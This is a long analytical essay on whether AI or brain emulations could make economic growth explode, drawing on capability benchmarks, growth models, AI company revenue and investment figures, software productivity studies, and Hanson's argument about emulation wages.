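A bigger problem is that METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If the next model could work alone for three months, the chart might show only that its horizon was at least 16 hours. The best-known evidence for smooth progress therefore becomes unreliable just as models approach projects that take days or weeks.

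Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on it and GPT-5 scored 150, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's page *GPT-6 Astra*. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Epoch AI's later estimate, with data to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score therefore sped up once and then rose steadily for two years. But a point on the index does not correspond to a fixed amount of useful work, so steady growth in the score could accompany a sudden change in what employers can do with a model.

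Scores on single benchmarks have risen much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best leading model scored about 0.5%. In the foundation's own tests, Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Part of such a rise can come from the program around the model. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard program and, on the same day, 99.9% with another program that used OpenAI's methods for managing what stays in the model's context.

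A steady improvement can produce a jump like this if a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it. On a 100-step task, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed on 0.6% of its attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds on 37%, and at 99.5% on 61%. ARC Prize does not score its games this way, but the example illustrates how a modest gain in reliability can look like a leap in ability. An index that averages many benchmarks smooths out such leaps, because they happen at different times on different benchmarks.

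### Does a worse version always come first?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that people usually build a slightly worse version of a machine before they build a good one. For example, he expected developers to be using an AI that was mediocre at improving AI before any AI was excellent at it. He concluded that AI would transform the economy before the most powerful systems arrived. His test was whether world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Such growth would still be very fast by ordinary standards, and the argument does not require brain emulations.

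Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* quotes Hanson's "Exactly" and asks whether Christiano's argument also covers emulations. In one sense it does, since the worm and fly models are already worse versions of a human emulation, but nobody can put them to work. Christiano's argument requires the worse version to be useful enough to spread and change the economy before the better one appears. Language models meet this condition. Emulations probably would not, unless sufficiently powerful computers were the last required technology to arrive and the economy had years to adjust while they became cheaper.

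Yudkowsky's main counterexample is the human brain. He said in the 2011 debate that it is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees cannot compete with one human. Evolution changed brains gradually, but science and industry appeared very quickly on an evolutionary timescale. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so they were never a serious attempt at either. AI developers aim directly at useful work and measure their progress towards it. Hanson instead attributed the gap between humans and chimpanzees to humans learning to live together in ways that let them pass on what they knew.

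A sudden change could also come late, when models no longer need people to do part of the work, even if the models' share has risen smoothly. Suppose a model does 90% of the work on a project almost instantly and people do the rest. The project then takes a tenth as long as it used to. At 99% it takes a hundredth as long, but human working time still limits its speed. At 100% that limit is gone, and the speed depends on computers and on experiments in the physical world.

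Christiano could reply that the project would already have become a hundred times faster by the time the model did 99% of the work, so nobody would be taken by surprise. How much warning that gives depends on how long models take to get from 90% to 100%. Firms and governments can watch the change and respond if it takes ten years, but if a single new model makes the whole jump, the transition could feel almost as abrupt as the one Hanson expected from emulations.

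## How would copying workers make an economy double within months?

Hanson expected emulations to cut the world economy's doubling time from about fifteen years to a few weeks, whether they arrived abruptly or gradually. He reasoned that firms can order as many machines as they can pay for, but the supply of skilled workers cannot be expanded that way, and that emulations would remove this limit because factories could make them with an adult's skills.

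### Why more machines are not enough

Economists often describe an economy's yearly output Y with the formula

Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

K is capital, meaning buildings, machines and roads. L is labour, A is the level of technology, and a is a number between 0 and 1, often about 0.3. With a at 0.3, if investors double the capital while the number of workers stays the same, output is multiplied by 2^0.3, an increase of about 23%. The next doubling of capital costs twice as much and adds another 23%, because each worker already has most of the tools that one person can use. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital.

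If workers and capital both double, output doubles too, since 2^a × 2^(1−a) = 2. But the human population grows by only about 1% a year, however much anyone invests. Growth therefore has to come mainly from better technology, which improves slowly.

Machine workers remove this limit. Investors can spend part of each year's output on capital and part on labour, keeping the ratio between them constant. Output then rises in proportion to total investment, without diminishing returns. Growth theorists call this an AK model, because output is a constant (A) times the capital stock (K), which now includes the workers.

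### How the price of a worker sets the pace

Suppose a machine worker costs C, including its share of the buildings, tools and power plants it needs, and earns V a year after running costs. Its owners spend everything it earns on more machine workers. A workforce of N then earns NV a year, which buys NV/C new workers:

dN/dt = (V/C) N

This growth is exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2 × C/V, or about 0.69 C/V years. If V is fixed at $50,000, the doubling time is proportional to C, the price of a worker.

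| Cost of a machine worker | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| $500,000 | 6.9 years |
| $100,000 | 17 months |
| $50,000 | 8 months |
| $10,000 | 7 weeks |
| $1,000 | 5 days |

Actual growth would be slower, since machines wear out and owners spend some of their income. If a $100,000 machine worker lasts three years, replacements use up two thirds of the earnings, and the doubling time rises from 17 months to about four years. If the owners of $50,000 workers reinvest only a fifth of the earnings, doubling takes three and a half years instead of eight months. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, argued that people's impatience to consume normally keeps investment low, and that only a technology with a much higher rate of return could switch the world to a mode where growth is limited by the world's wealth.

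The last row of the table does not include the time it takes to build anything. If three months pass between paying for a machine worker and putting it to work, the $10,000 workers double in 14 weeks instead of 7, and the $1,000 workers in nearly five weeks instead of five days. The cheaper the workers become, the more the doubling time depends on how fast factories can make more factories, chips and power plants.

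Hanson used this floor as his estimate of the economy's doubling time. In his blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he wrote that factories today can usually double capital in a few weeks to a few months. If factories could also make substitutes for almost all workers, he thought it plausible that the economy would double "every month or so". That is close to his estimate in *The Age of Em*.

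His figure for factories may be too optimistic for a whole economy. Suppose a plant worth $1 billion ships $4 billion of goods a year but buys $3 billion of steel, parts and electricity to make them. It adds only $1 billion of value a year, so it takes a year to produce its own value, rather than the three months implied by its total sales. For the whole economy to double in a month, the mines, steelworks and power plants have to double in a month as well.

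### Hanson's cautious model

Hanson's formal model does not produce a doubling time of weeks. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, separates computers from other capital because their price falls much faster. The growth rate of output is

g = (g_A + α g_H + γ p) / (1 − β − γ)

where g_A is the growth rate of general technology, g_H that of the human population, and p the rate at which computer prices fall. The exponents α, β and γ measure how much labour, ordinary capital and computers contribute to output. Hanson set them at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02. He let technology improve by 1% a year, the population grow by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 35%. The result is a familiar growth rate of 4.3%, or a doubling every 16 years.

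When computers become cheap enough to replace people, labour's exponent of 0.25 moves from α to γ. Growth jumps to 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months. If people keep some jobs, such as personal service for customers who want a human, labour's exponent falls only to 0.05 and output doubles every 27 months.

Almost all of this acceleration comes from falling computer prices. If prices don't fall (p is zero), the formula gives a growth rate of 4.3% even with machine workers, the same as before they arrived. Copying alone adds little growth here because Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output. He chose them to be conservative and noted that growth theorists often prefer constant or increasing returns. With exponents 20% larger, the doubling time falls below six months.

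Hanson also tried letting technology improve with experience instead of at a fixed rate. In this version, lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 the model no longer had a steady growth rate. The results are too sensitive to this exponent for the model to predict the growth rate.

Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* mainly objects that an AK model needs returns to capital of exactly one. Slightly lower returns eventually bring growth back to normal, and slightly higher ones send output to infinity. The objection is sound for the distant future, but growth can take a long time to slow down. If output is proportional to capital raised to the power 0.95, growth is still 71% of its original rate after capital has grown a thousandfold. With an exponent of 0.77, growth falls to about 20% of its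 original rate, so an economy that began by doubling every month would then take about five months to double.

Hanson argued in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) that only labour is a large enough part of the economy to cause such a jump. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, whereas even radical nanotechnology would mainly cheapen the capital used in manufacturing, which was under 10% of American output. He thought that making workers as needed could "double or quadruple growth rates", but that alone would still leave the economy doubling only every four to eight years. The rest of the speed-up would come from the falling cost of computers and from faster innovation, as more people used and studied them.

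### The pattern in history

Hanson's other argument for a doubling time of weeks is that the growth rate has jumped before. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits two kinds of curve to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. There are no records of output for most of that time, so the estimates come from guesses about population, on the assumption that people lived near subsistence. One kind of curve adds up four exponentials, and the other blends three and allows each transition to be sharp or slow.

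| Era | Doubling time, three blended | Doubling time, four added |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Unnamed | none | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |

In the blended curve, which Hanson preferred, foraging grew about 150 times as fast as the largest animal brains had before it, farming about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. He divided industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios and got a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. These figures come from his May 2000 revision. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote of a doubling time "measured in days, not years".

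The forecast is less precise than its narrow range suggests, because the range comes from only three ratios, one of them about brains rather than economies. The curve with four exponentials fits nearly as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%, and gives possible doubling times of about three weeks, five weeks, one year or four years. Someone who preferred that curve could accept the method and still expect the economy to take a year or more to double.

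The 6.3-year doubling time is also doubtful. No one has seen the world economy double that fast. In Hanson's preferred fit, growth is still speeding up, and industry's contribution overtakes the older economy's only in 2020. But he wrote in his 2008 article that output from 1950 to 2003 gave little evidence that growth had accelerated recently. He used a doubling time of fifteen years there, and said that a speed-up of 60 to 250 times would cut it to between a week and a month. Dividing fifteen years by 60 and by 250 gives three months and three weeks, and his range fits the older 6.3-year figure better.

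Hanson checked his method by fitting the curves to pre-1900 data alone. The sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth in output over the twentieth century, and the actual growth was 37-fold. The blended curve predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the transition to industry too late, though it got industry's doubling time almost right. He concluded that the method is better at predicting growth rates than dates. Some of his dates for the next transition, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when he published them, and others fell between 2067 and 2120.

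There may have been no separate eras. Holden Karnofsky notes in *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* that the modern speed-up could be a new mode of growth or part of a continuous acceleration. Hanson tested one curve of continuous acceleration, and it fitted much worse, with an average error of 10%. The curve also went to infinity in 2004.

Besides the pattern, Hanson draws on standard growth theory, which already explains how factories that make workers could have such a large effect. He thinks this makes them a better candidate than an "intelligence explosion", in which clever machines design cleverer ones. He points out that people can imagine millions of feedback loops in an economy, but hardly any have ever changed its growth rate, so being able to imagine a loop doesn't make it likely to do so.

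### Growth models without emulations

Newer work on AI in general has reached similar conclusions. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, found that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if capital can replace labour very effectively. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments for and against in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, and put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They define "explosive" as more than 30% a year, a rate at which the economy doubles in about 2.6 years or less. Their conclusion therefore supports Hanson's much shorter doubling times far less than the word "explosive" suggests.

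One of their models has no technological progress at all. Investors put a share s of output into capital and AI workers, and growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than

s^(10/7) × $150,000

This price covers only the computer and its electricity. Erdil and Besiroglu took an estimate that the brain does 10^15 operations a second and calculated that hardware to match it cost about $15,000. A saving rate of about 20% would then be enough for explosive growth, and many Western countries have saved that much. If the brain does ten times as many operations, the hardware costs $150,000 and explosive growth looks unlikely until hardware gets cheaper.

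Monthly doubling is far harder to reach in this model. Growth is proportional to the saving rate, but a tenfold fall in the price of an AI worker makes growth only five times as fast, because buildings and tools don't get cheaper when computers do. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the average American works with more than $400,000 of capital. For output to double every month, an AI worker would have to cost about $1,300 if people saved everything they produced, and about $130 if they saved a fifth.

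AI workers can also speed up growth by looking for better technology. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, but Erdil and Besiroglu calculate from existing estimates that growth would keep accelerating even if doubling all labour and capital raised output by only about 60%. If so, returns do not have to be exactly constant, which weakens the objection about sensitivity. The argument still depends on AI being able to replace researchers.

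Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation that anyone can run with their own assumptions. Investment buys computing power and better algorithms. As developers use more computing power for training, AI can do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, and the extra output pays for more investment. Users choose the gap between the computing power at which automation takes off and the amount needed to automate every task. If the gap is five powers of ten, each tenfold increase in computing power automates another fifth of the tasks that people were still doing at the start.

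*GATE* includes obstacles to growth that a simple AK model leaves out. Building computers or other capital faster costs more per unit, and users can add an input, such as land, that no one can produce. But *GATE* omits shortages of training data, which might make it too optimistic, and any effect of AI on research outside AI, which might make it too pessimistic. It also assumes a single planner who invests for everyone's benefit, whereas real firms may invest less in research because their rivals share the gains. *GATE* is therefore more useful for seeing which assumptions matter than for predicting a growth rate.

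### Running out of land and energy

Even an economy that can make its own workers needs land and energy. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people now use, and that cities and other built-up areas take up 1.5% of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold before either ran short, even without gains in efficiency.

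A hundredfold increase takes more than seventeen years at 30% a year, so the limit doesn't rule out explosive growth as Erdil and Besiroglu define it. At one doubling a month, the same increase takes less than seven months, so Hanson's economy would reach the limit within a year if output depended on land and energy as it does now.

Hanson has two answers. He expects the new mode to last only a year or so, and by his count farming lasted only about seven doublings and foraging nine. He also expects emulations to need much less room than people. Many would work in virtual offices, and others might have bodies a few millimetres tall, so billions could live in a single skyscraper. This helps with land more than with energy, since the computers still need electricity and cooling.

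The speed of construction is a more serious problem. Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, where the economy grew about 10% a year for a long time and about 15% at its peak. They think AI could plausibly help double that peak rate to 30%. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. Hanson can reply that China was short of skilled workers and an emulation economy would not be, but no country has grown nearly fast enough to show whether a shortage of skilled workers is the main constraint.

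### Tasks that machines cannot do

If machines do most tasks cheaply but people still have to do the rest, the remaining tasks limit the whole economy. Erdil and Besiroglu summarise *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, as finding that growth can remain limited even when automation is nearly complete, because the tasks that are hard to automate are still essential.

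Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how much output could rise. Let f be the share of tasks that only people can do, and suppose machines do all the others at almost no cost. Output then rises by a factor of

f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that measures how badly an economy copes when it has plenty of one kind of work and little of another. The further ρ is below zero, the worse it copes. If ρ is −1 and people keep 10% of tasks, output rises 100-fold. People moving out of the automated tasks put ten times as much labour into the remaining ones, and the abundance of everything else makes that labour ten times as productive. If ρ is −2 and people keep 25%, output rises only eightfold.

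An eightfold rise is three doublings, after which growth depends on the scarce human tasks again. Over ten years, that is 23% a year, below Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold. They consider these values pessimistic, because studies of how easily American firms substitute capital for labour suggest that ρ is between about −1.2 and −0.14. But they accept that 25% might be realistic if AI is so unreliable that people have to supervise it. Their formula also assumes unlimited machine labour, and they estimated in 2023 that all the world's computers could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

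In Hanson's cautious model, people keep some jobs and the economy still doubles every 27 months. This seems to answer the objection, but he chose a formula in which enough machine work can always make up for scarce human work (a ρ of zero). With a negative ρ, the same human jobs would eventually stop the growth. So whether an economy can keep doubling with people in a few essential jobs depends on how well other work can substitute for theirs.

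### What a complete substitute adds

If an owner can add a worker by renting another computer, investment can increase the supply of labour, whether or not the software came from a brain scan. But sustaining growth for many doublings requires a complete substitute for human workers, or at least one that keeps taking over the tasks that remain. An emulation would meet this condition for mental work, since it could learn any desk job that the scanned person could have learned, including jobs created after the scan. For physical work it would also need a good robot body, which brain scanning does not provide. Without such bodies, an economy of emulations would still depend on people for jobs such as pouring concrete and repairing pipes.

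Emulation also affects how suddenly growth speeds up. Hanson compares the tasks in an economy to a landscape and machines to a rising sea. The tasks at which people have the greatest advantage are on the highest ground. Emulations would have about the same strengths and weaknesses as people, so for them the landscape is a wide plateau. Once they become slightly cheaper than human workers, they would take over almost all tasks at once. Software that is much better at some tasks than at others would take them over a few at a time.

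Piecemeal automation can still end in very fast growth. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula with a ρ of −1, lowering the share of tasks that only people can do from 90% to 89% raises output by about 2%. Lowering the share from 10% to 9% raises output by 23%, and lowering it from 2% to 1% quadruples output.

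## Have language models begun to speed up economic growth?

Companies that sell language models already double their revenue within months, as fast as Hanson expected a whole economy of emulations to grow. The rest of the economy is growing much more slowly. American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, which is fast for a rich country, but at that rate output takes more than sixteen years to double.

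### Revenue and data centres

OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*), doubling about every seven months. The 2026 figures are less certain. The Business Times reported a figure of over $40 billion (August 2026, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). Six weeks later, Axios cited unnamed sources who put it at nearly $70 billion (September 2026, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Counting from the end of 2025, the lower figure implies a doubling time of about seven and a half months and the higher one about five. Annualised revenue at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a single source quoted by Reuters (August 2026,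 *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*).

Revenue has grown faster than the forecaster Ege Erdil expected. He said in a 2025 Epoch AI podcast that in late 2023 he had expected the leading AI companies to need ten years to reach $30 billion or $100 billion a year. He called his mistake about revenue more informative than the models' progress in mathematics, because customers pay for what is useful to them.

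Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in at most about $135 billion a year, roughly 0.1% of world output. If that revenue quadrupled in a year, it would add less than 0.4% to world output, and less still if customers paid for it by cutting other spending. But if it somehow kept quadrupling, it would add up to 1.4% in the second year and nearly 6% in the third. So normal GDP growth today is weak evidence about growth a few years from now.

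Investment is growing more slowly than revenue, but from a much larger base. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). At that pace, their spending doubles in about 15 months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. This capacity limits how many model instances can run at once, so it is the closest thing yet to Hanson's growing population of machine workers.

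Unlike the machine workers in the simplest growth model, AI does not yet earn enough to fund its own expansion. Cunningham and colleagues note that most of the money AI companies spend still comes from outside investors rather than customers. The growth of computing capacity therefore depends on investors continuing to expect profits.

### What the building boom adds to GDP

In November, the Commerce Department raised its estimate of American growth in the third quarter of 2026 from 3.4% to 4.3%, the fastest pace in three years (Reuters, *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher*). Business spending on equipment grew at a 21.8% rate. In the first estimate, investment grew at a 37.4% rate in information-processing equipment and 9.6% in software (Wiseman 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*).

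These rates overstate what AI adds to GDP, because much of the equipment comes from abroad. Suppose a company builds a $100 million data centre with $60 million of imported chips. Statisticians add $100 million to investment and subtract $60 million for imports, so GDP rises by $40 million. *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, quotes analysts who calculate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off American growth in the third quarter. The same equipment also counts as investment, which largely cancels out the subtraction, so the report is wrong to conclude that AI is holding the economy back.

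Kommersant also reports an early-2026 Oxford Economics forecast that AI investment would add 0.4 percentage points to growth. If that is roughly right, AI investment accounts for about a tenth of the 4.3% growth. Consumer spending, which is more than two thirds of the economy, grew at 4.2%. Data centres also competed with other construction. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, partly blames them for a 3.3% fall in housing investment.

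A single quarter is weak evidence of a trend. Growth was 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Building a data centre also adds to GDP even if the centre is never used, but Hanson's prediction is about what the machines produce once they are running.

| Quantity | Recent growth | Doubling time |
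|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | 2 to 3.5 times since the end of 2025 | 5 to 7.5 months |
| World AI computing capacity | 3.3 times a year | 7 months |
| Four firms' capital spending | 77% a year | 15 months |
| US investment in information-processing equipment | 37.4% a year | 2.2 years |
| US GDP | 4.3% a year | 16.5 years |

The American economy would have to grow about 200 times as fast as it did in that quarter to double every month, and about 33 times as fast to double every six months. Even the 30% a year that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive is seven times that quarter's rate of 4.3%. By coincidence, Hanson's cautious model also gives 4.3% growth for an economy with no machine workers.

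### More firms use AI than profit from it

In responses to one Census Bureau survey question, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, August 2026) discuss the figures. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, every firm would be using AI in another thirteen years. New technologies seldom spread at a constant rate, so this is not a forecast, but adoption is clearly growing much more slowly than computing capacity. Existing users can also do far more with AI than before, which a yes-or-no question does not measure.

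Large companies have been faster to adopt agents. *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consultancy McKinsey (August 2026), found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, or less than half a percent a year. These are impressions, and an executive might not notice a gain of 1% or 2%. GDP may also miss some of the benefit. Cunningham and colleagues cite another study in which researchers asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots. The researchers estimated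 that the benefit to users is substantially larger than chatbot companies' revenue.

### Why a faster task adds so little

AI has helped most in software, where researchers can follow code from the first line to the finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They used Microsoft's records and other data to see when each developer began using an AI tool. They compared each one with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, because by 2026 many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately.

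The tools came in three generations, from autocomplete to agents that work alone on a task. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

| What developers produced | Multiple of previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

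Developers made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, including 40 hours of coding. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the release takes 64 hours, and the team can ship 56% more. Even if coding took no time, the team could ship only 67% more.

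Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, where some of the gains could be.

The last step is to estimate the effect of software gains on the whole economy. If software were 3% of the economy and became 30% more productive, total output would rise by about 0.9% over the years the change took.

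*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that tried to double its engineers' productivity. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09.

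Only part of that increase was due to AI. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods, which compared each new user only with colleagues who had not yet started, gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The team thinks these methods understate an effect that grows with practice. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects begun since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% estimate is uncertain. The difference matters because many companies depend on old code.

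The number of pull requests grew faster than the number of people to check them, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by software rose from about 19% to 84%. The company thus eased the review bottleneck partly by automating review. Changes were not reversed more often, though the reversal rate is only a rough measure of quality. The study did not measure the value of the additional code. He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case.

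An earlier study, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), used a program trained to recognise AI-written code to estimate that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. The abstract published with the study's data, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), reports a resulting increase of only 3.6% in online code contributions.

Demirer and colleagues summarise the bottlenecks as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. When either becomes 10% cheaper relative to the other, a producer increases its relative use by only about 2.5%. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, this elasticity corresponds to a ρ of −3, well below the range they give for American firms. If the whole economy were this rigid, automating 90% of tasks would raise output about 22-fold, compared with 100-fold at a ρ of −1. The economy is probably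 more flexible than a team of programmers, since over the years firms can reorganise and customers can buy different things.

### AI that speeds up AI research

These bottlenecks would matter less if AI improved fast enough to take over the remaining human tasks. The usual reason for expecting this is a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more.

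The most striking evidence is Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (September 2026). "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude does not work without people in any of the areas Anthropic measured. Anthropic produced the figure by having its own models rate internal messages and documents. It acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

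Anthropic has also said that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds traces of AI in only 17% of recent pull requests in public AI projects from 224 organisations. That figure is a minimum, because AI-written code need not leave a trace. Public projects may also differ from the work inside a leading company.

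A language model can do a large share of the work without speeding up progress. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic reports no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Its researchers face the same bottleneck as the software company. Claude now writes code faster than people can review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (June 2026).

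Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the loop would have to be to keep accelerating without more researchers or computers. They measure AI's ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and multiply three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per point × points per unit of efficiency > 1

Cunningham and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in research effort eventually makes AI algorithms 1% more efficient, because research effort and efficiency have both been growing about threefold a year. Algorithms 2.7 times as efficient add about 6.5 points to a model's score. For each point gained to lead to the next, a model that scores one point higher must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. That makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which is just enough to add another point.

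Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, which is too little for the loop to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR raised a similar doubt about an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, because people find it hard to judge such gains accurately.

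But 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the effect would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Their calculation also leaves out the money loop, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more computers. Including it would lower the threshold. The 9% is therefore decent evidence that the loop in their calculation was, on average, too weak to reach the threshold between early 2025 and mid-2026, but weak evidence about the latest models.

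The loop could also speed up and then stall. Some algorithms are close to their limits. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, for example, no researcher, human or artificial, can more than double its speed. New ideas also need testing, and OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs. Adding AI researchers would help less if they had to wait for the same computers.

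Even a self-sustaining loop of AI improving AI might not raise GDP much at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Since AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, it could become very good at making AI more efficient while remaining mediocre at running a building site.

### Does ordinary growth count against Hanson?

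Hanson's prediction about growth assumes a machine that can replace almost any worker. Language-model agents do not yet meet that condition. People still supervise them even at Anthropic, which has a strong incentive to automate its own research. So the prediction remains untested.

Hanson's cautious model also predicts growth under partial automation, which helps answer the objection that this defence could excuse any amount of slow growth because there will always be some task that machines cannot do. If computers took over 1% of labour's contribution to output, his formula would give growth of 4.5% a year instead of 4.3%. That difference would be too small to detect in quarterly figures that swing between 0.1% and 4.3%. If they took over 10%, growth would be 6.4%, which would be obvious after a few years.

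The bottlenecks in software are already evidence against that model's assumption that machine work can always make up for scarce human work. Without that assumption, machines taking over 10% of the work would add less to growth, and most of the gains would come late. Slow growth at this early stage is consistent with late gains, but also with AI never transforming the economy.

Meeting Hanson's condition might not be enough either. In their 2025 conversation, Matthew Barnett expected faster change than Erdil did, but he was only 70% or 80% sure that an AI as good as people at everything and cheap to run would make the economy grow by more than 30% a year.

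## Would wages fall to the cost of running a copy?

Fast growth does not guarantee high wages. Even in an economy that doubles every month, a worker can expect to earn little if a copy can do the same job for a few thousand dollars a year. Hanson worked through this problem in 1994 with the example of a contract lawyer.

### The contract lawyer

Someone offers to pay for a copy of an emulated lawyer who doesn't mind either way whether more people like her exist. The original would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start with only the lawyer's skills. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, she might agree even if the copy had to borrow the money for its own brain and body and repay it from its earnings.

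An emulation who agrees to be copied once has the same reason to agree again. Each copy lowers the wage a little, and she stops only when the wage reaches the lowest she will accept. Most emulations may refuse to copy themselves on such terms, but copies of the few who accept can fill every job in the trade. Hanson's argument needs only enough willing people that they can't collude to keep wages high. A clan with no rivals could keep its wages up by limiting its numbers, as a monopolist limits output.

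Suppose that 100,000 human contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year each, and that clients would keep spending the same total of $10 billion a year whatever a lawyer costs. Suppose also that a copy needs $8,000 a year for hardware, power, loan repayments and whatever else makes its life worth living. Copying then continues until the wage falls to $8,000 and there are 1.25 million lawyers, nearly all of them copies. One lawyer willing to be copied could supply them in 21 rounds of doubling.

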